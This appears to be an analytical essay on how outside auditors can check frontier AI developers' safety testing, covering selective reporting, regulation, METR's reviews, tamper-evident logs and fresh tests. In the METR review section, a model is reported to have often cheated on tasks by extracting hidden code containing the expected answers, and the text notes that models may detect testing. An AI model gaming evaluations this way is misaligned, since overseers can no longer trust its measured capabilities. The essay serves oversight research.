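The European Union's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and that the Code doesn't say what any of these involves. They suggest matching the three standards to three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. At the next, they can see some of its internal workings and receive substantial information about it. At the highest, they can examine everything and retrain the model.

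For models that pose systemic risks, the Code expects independent outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies must keep their safety documentation for ten years and give the EU's AI Office random samples of inputs and outputs from their evaluations. Random samples prevent a company from showing only the best answers in a run, but it could still show only its best run.

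Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise the results of their assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that advertised one clean batch of tests and hid 19 others might break that rule, but no one could enforce it without learning of the hidden batches.

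The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law, which requires developers to publish frameworks and summaries. It would have required large developers to record the tests and results used in any assessment of a model, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, and to keep the records until five years after the model went out of use. This requirement arguably still left out tests that the developer ran and then discarded. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

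None of these provisions makes a developer explain why it stopped testing.

### Two published reviews

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how something like optional stopping can enter a safety case without anyone intending it. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer hard enough for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Five people gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

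METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It objected that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous survey would have been compatible with a 49% chance. METR saw the survey questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but warned that the follow-ups could bias the answers towards low risk.

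Anthropic followed up with the five people who gave worrying answers but didn't check the other 11 people's reassuring answers for mistakes. This biased the result toward reassurance, even if all five had good reasons to change their minds. If one in ten first answers was a mistake, about one of the 11 reassuring answers would have been wrong. Anthropic could have removed this bias by following up with all 16 people.

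METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR therefore rated its agreement with each claim separately from the quality of Anthropic's reasoning and information. Other auditors should do the same, because a reader told only that the auditor agrees may credit the developer for evidence that came from elsewhere.

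Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. The veto mattered less because METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. The veto could still have made METR more cautious about what it wrote, although Anthropic requested no redactions.

In the other review, METR (2026) ran its own tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a separate version without safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, so the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

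| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so it could have reported only the 11.3-hour estimate and still followed its own rules. Instead, it published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. An auditor who receives only a score from a developer can't make this comparison, so the auditor also needs the runs and the scoring rules.

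METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so in this review too the conclusion rested mostly on evidence from outside the auditor's own tests. In its summary, METR describes its access and scoring in detail but doesn't say what ended the testing. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers should therefore not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

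Both companies cooperated voluntarily. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has the authority to request an outside review of its risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

### Plans, logs and further tests

Brundage and colleagues recommend registering an evaluation's questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. A filed plan would keep Alder from claiming to have followed Cedar's plan, and would show how the developer meant to score the answers. But a developer could run 72 prompts in private, see that the model passes them all, and then file a plan to run the same 72. To prevent this, the auditor should draw the prompts after the developer files the plan.

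A tamper-evident log makes it harder to remove a run afterwards. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so the codes no longer match if someone changes or deletes an old entry. If the developer sends the auditor the latest code every day, it can't alter earlier entries unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues want such logs across a company's whole infrastructure, which is one reason they place them at level 4. A log of safety tests alone would be much simpler and could start sooner. It would show that nobody had altered the recorded runs, but not that the developer had recorded every run. To find unrecorded runs, the auditor would have to rely on staff interviews, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, whom Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding.

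The right to continue testing helps an auditor even if the developer keeps no log. When 1,000 developers, half of them with safe models, could stop at the auditor's threshold, 500 safe models and about 26 unsafe ones were approved. Suppose the auditor instead runs 100 more tests on each of these models and approves it only if the combined likelihood ratio for 1% over 5% is still at least 19. This allows at most two failures in the new tests. About 460 safe models and three unsafe ones would still be approved. If approving a safe model counts as 1 and approving an unsafe one as −19, the auditor's total gain rises from almost nothing to about 400. The auditor should fix the number of extra tests in advance, because an auditor who wanted to reject a model could otherwise stop when the results favored rejection.

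An auditor who suspects hidden runs can ignore the developer's record and count only new tests. Under the rule of 200 tests with at most three failures, about 86% of safe models and 1% of unsafe ones pass, however many batches the developer ran beforehand. The prompts must be new to the developer as well as to the model. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's prompts. They also suggest adding marked items to the test set, so that an auditor can later check whether a model was trained on it. Fresh tests don't help with a model that can always tell when it is being tested, and they are impractical for claims about very rare failures.

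If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say that the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch ran 20 batches and hid 19 of them, which cuts the likelihood ratio for a clean batch from 19.5 to 8.7. Birch then refuses to show its log. If developers with nothing to hide would refuse 10% of the time, and those hiding 19 batches would refuse 80% of the time, the probability that Birch hid batches rises to 47% and the ratio falls to 3.6. An auditor who began at even odds would end at 78%, instead of 90% without the refusal.

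Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood, sees a dilemma here. If assessors make their best guess about what they can't see, a developer that is doing surprisingly badly gains by hiding it. If they mark developers down for secrecy, their scores no longer reflect the real risk, and a safe developer can dismiss them. The website AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the site less credible. The auditor can avoid part of this dilemma by publishing two figures, one that assumes the record is complete and one that allows for the developer's refusal to share it. In the example these would be 95% and 78%, and Birch could close the gap by opening its log.

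### Cost, delay and confidentiality

Developers have reasonable objections to deep audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Charnock and colleagues add that companies need staff to supervise outsiders, and that long evaluations can interfere with release dates. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides negotiate less.

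Most of the burden comes from access to models and the auditor's own work. A developer that already stores its test results can easily list its runs, but further tests take more effort. A hundred short prompts may take an hour, but a hundred long software tasks could delay a release. If the developer and auditor agree on the extra tests in advance, the developer can plan for them and the auditor can begin while the developer is still testing.

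Confidentiality is a stronger objection to some kinds of access than to others. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safeguards could learn how to defeat those safeguards, and even the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can let evaluators run such analyses through a controlled interface without handing over the model. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where small teams examine the other company's secrets in isolated rooms.

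A list of test runs contains far less dangerous information. Competitors could learn from it how often a company trains new versions, but the company can give it to the auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The public then has to trust a conclusion without seeing the facts behind it, which Buck calls "evidence-laundering". The auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the number of runs, the total passes and failures, and the reason testing ended. In its report on the four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. An auditor who has seen the full log could make the same statement about test runs.
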